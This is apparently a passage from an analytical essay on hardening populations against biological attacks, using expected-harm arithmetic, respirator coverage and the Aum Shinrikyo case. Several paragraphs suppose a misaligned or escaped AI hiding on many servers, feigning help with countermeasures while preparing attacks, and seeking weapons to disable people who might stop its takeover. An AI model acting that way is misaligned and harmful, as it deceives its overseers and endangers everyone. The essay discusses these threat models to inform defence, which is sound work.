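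Two measures that are too weak individually can together bring the number of people each case infects below one. If respirators cut transmission by 60 per cent and cleaner air cuts the rest by 60 per cent, each case infects 0.96 others (6 × 0.4 × 0.4). With only one measure, each case would infect 2.4. If Buterin is right that such measures could together cut the spread by a factor of 10 to 20, each case would infect between 0.3 and 0.6 others.

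The result also depends on how many people use the equipment. Suppose that respirators filter 99 per cent of particles in both directions and that people meet at random. Almost all transmission then happens when neither person is wearing one. If 45 per cent of people wear them, each case infects about 1.8 others, and if 62 per cent do, each case infects about 0.9. The behaviour of about a sixth of the population therefore determines whether the outbreak grows or dies out.

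The example simplifies real outbreaks. People have to take respirators off to eat and sleep, often next to the people they are most likely to infect, so more people would have to wear them the rest of the time. But many people would stay at home without being told to, which the example ignores. It also assumes that cases are spread evenly, whereas an attacker might start several outbreaks at once. That would multiply the number of cases in every column but wouldn't change which outbreaks grow.

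### Expected harm from each attempt

We can combine the chance of success with the damage done in each case:

expected harm = attempts × [p × harm if successful + (1 − p) × harm if failed].

Suppose a successful attack does 1,000 units of harm and a failed one does 10. If the true chance of success is 0.60, each attempt does an average of 600 + 4, or 604 units of harm. If hardening cuts that chance to 0.05, the average falls to 50 + 9.5, or 59.5. This is a reduction of about 90 per cent even if nobody is deterred, because the formula doesn't include the attacker's beliefs.

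Perfect deterrence would also save the remaining 59.5. In this example, hardening prevents about nine tenths of the harm even if the attacker never hears about it, and correcting the attacker's false belief could prevent at most another tenth.

This assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. Attempts would have to increase about tenfold to cancel the gain. Hardening gives attackers no obvious reason to try more often, but it might indirectly lead to more attempts, because an attacker that fails may still be around to try again.

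As defences improve, failed attacks cause a larger share of the remaining harm. Their share is less than 1 per cent when p is 0.60, about 16 per cent when p is 0.05, and about half when p is 0.01. Once p falls below 0.01, a defender gains more from limiting the damage done by failed attacks than from making success less likely. Many measures do both. For example, a respirator that helps to defeat an attack also protects its wearer while the attack is failing.

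### Attackers who try again

Snyder-Beattie assumes the world would quickly stop anyone who released a dangerous disease. A country could be invaded and a terrorist hunted down. He concedes that this is less certain with an AI, which might be hidden on many servers or pretend to help with countermeasures while preparing the next attack.

That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until it succeeds or somebody stops it, and let s be the chance of stopping it after each failure. A given attempt leads to another with probability (1 − p)(1 − s), so the expected number of attempts is

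1 / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − s)].

Multiplying this by the harm per attempt gives the expected total.

| Chance of stopping the attacker after each failure | Total harm before hardening (p = 0.60) | Total harm after hardening (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,007 | 1,190 |
| 10% | 944 | 410 |
| 50% | 755 | 113 |
| 90% | 629 | 66 |

If nobody ever stops the attacker, hardening slightly increases the total harm, because the attacker still succeeds eventually, after an average of 20 attempts instead of fewer than two, and the failed attempts also do harm. The top row doesn't include the value of this delay, which people could use to find the attacker or improve the defences. Even a 10 per cent chance of stopping the attacker after each failure makes hardening well worth having.

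Japan had almost no chance of stopping Aum after its biological attacks, because nobody knew they had happened. Danzig, quoted by Fox News, says terrorists need time for trial and error. If the authorities detect a failed attack, they have a chance to stop the group before it can try again. The attacker might also conclude from the failure that the defences are strong, and stop of its own accord. Aum's failures changed Asahara's mind about biological weapons, but only after several attempts.

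### Switching weapons and trying harder

An attacker that learns how strong the defences are might choose a different weapon instead of giving up. The formula includes only biological attacks, so Aum's switch to sarin would count as a success for the defence, although 20 people died.

Suppose the alternative weapon does an average of 100 units of harm per attempt. An attacker that wrongly persisted with disease against a hardened population would do only 59.5, so one that correctly gave up on disease and used the alternative would do more harm. Asahara suspected the Americans of exploiting this by encouraging groups like his to waste their efforts on biology. The cult's failing biological programme used up money and attention that might otherwise have gone into sarin.

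Deliberately encouraging the mistake would be reckless. Aum's biological attacks were harmless because the cult was incompetent, but in the example a competent attacker would still have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with each attempt. Some attackers would also find it harder to switch to another weapon. A cult that wanted to kill many people could use any weapon that did so, but a misaligned AI trying to take over would need one that could disable most of the people who might stop it, and few weapons could. If the AI had robot armies, as Consensus-1 does in AI 2027, protecting people against disease would matter much less.

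An attacker might also respond to stronger defences by preparing for longer or attacking on a larger scale. If this raised its chance of success from 0.05 to 0.15, harm per attempt would rise from 59.5 to 158.5 units. That is a serious loss, but about a quarter of the 604 units before hardening. Snyder-Beattie expects technology to favour the defender in the long run. In the short run, he worries that AI speeds up design more than manufacturing, so a hostile AI could develop weapons faster than a friendly AI could produce masks, even if the friendly AI were smarter. If so, the masks need to be stockpiled in advance.

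Both responses require the attacker to know about the hardening. An attacker whose belief tracking (λ) is close to zero would neither switch weapons nor increase its efforts, because it would be preparing for the weak defences it remembered. An attacker with high λ would know about the hardening, and might hold back, switch or try harder. Publishing the strength of the defences therefore has a further drawback, which is larger when the attacker has good alternatives to disease.

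Snyder-Beattie also mentions an escaped AI that knows its odds are poor but attacks anyway because it expects other companies to build more powerful systems soon. He hopes hardening would make biological weapons less attractive to such a system, but if its alternative to attacking is bad enough, hardening will limit the damage without preventing the attempt.

### Complacency and panic

The people being protected can also undo some of the benefit. *The Four Pillars* assumes that they would wear respirators properly because infection would mean certain death. A failing attack would look much less frightening. If most people who caught the disease recovered, many might stop wearing respirators, and in the earlier example a fall from 62 to 45 per cent is enough to make a shrinking outbreak grow. Snyder-Beattie's explanation of COVID-19 implies that this risk is greatest for diseases of moderate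 severity.

Governments can become complacent too. After ten years without an attack, a programme that costs up to $100 million a year to run is easy to cut. Respirators are less vulnerable to cuts because a government that has bought them once is protected for a decade or two. False alarms may make complacency worse. BioWatch, the federal programme that tests the air in American cities, has reported 149 detections in more than seven million tests, and none proved to be an attack. Officials who have seen so many false alarms might be slow to believe a real one, much as the Japanese police left their samples untested.

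Fear could have the opposite effect and make a failed attack do far more harm than the disease itself. In the expected-harm example, a failed attack on a hardened population would have to do about 583 units of harm instead of 10 to cancel the whole benefit of hardening. Ordinary disruption wouldn't do nearly that much harm, but a war that started because one country blamed another for the outbreak might.

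Snyder-Beattie thinks that people usually help each other in disasters, and that stories about neighbours killing each other are unrealistic. He is more worried about conflict between countries that have protected themselves and countries that haven't. His interviewer added that people do turn on each other in long sieges, when food runs out. This suggests that protecting essential workers would also help prevent violence, by keeping food and power available.

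Governments can also overreact by preparing for the last attack. After somebody posted anthrax to American media offices and Congress in 2001, federal spending on biodefence rose from about $700 million that year to nearly $8 billion in 2005. A congressional investigation reported in 2021 that nearly half of the national stockpile's budget over the previous decade had gone to anthrax vaccine. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the stockpile did not have enough masks for essential workers.
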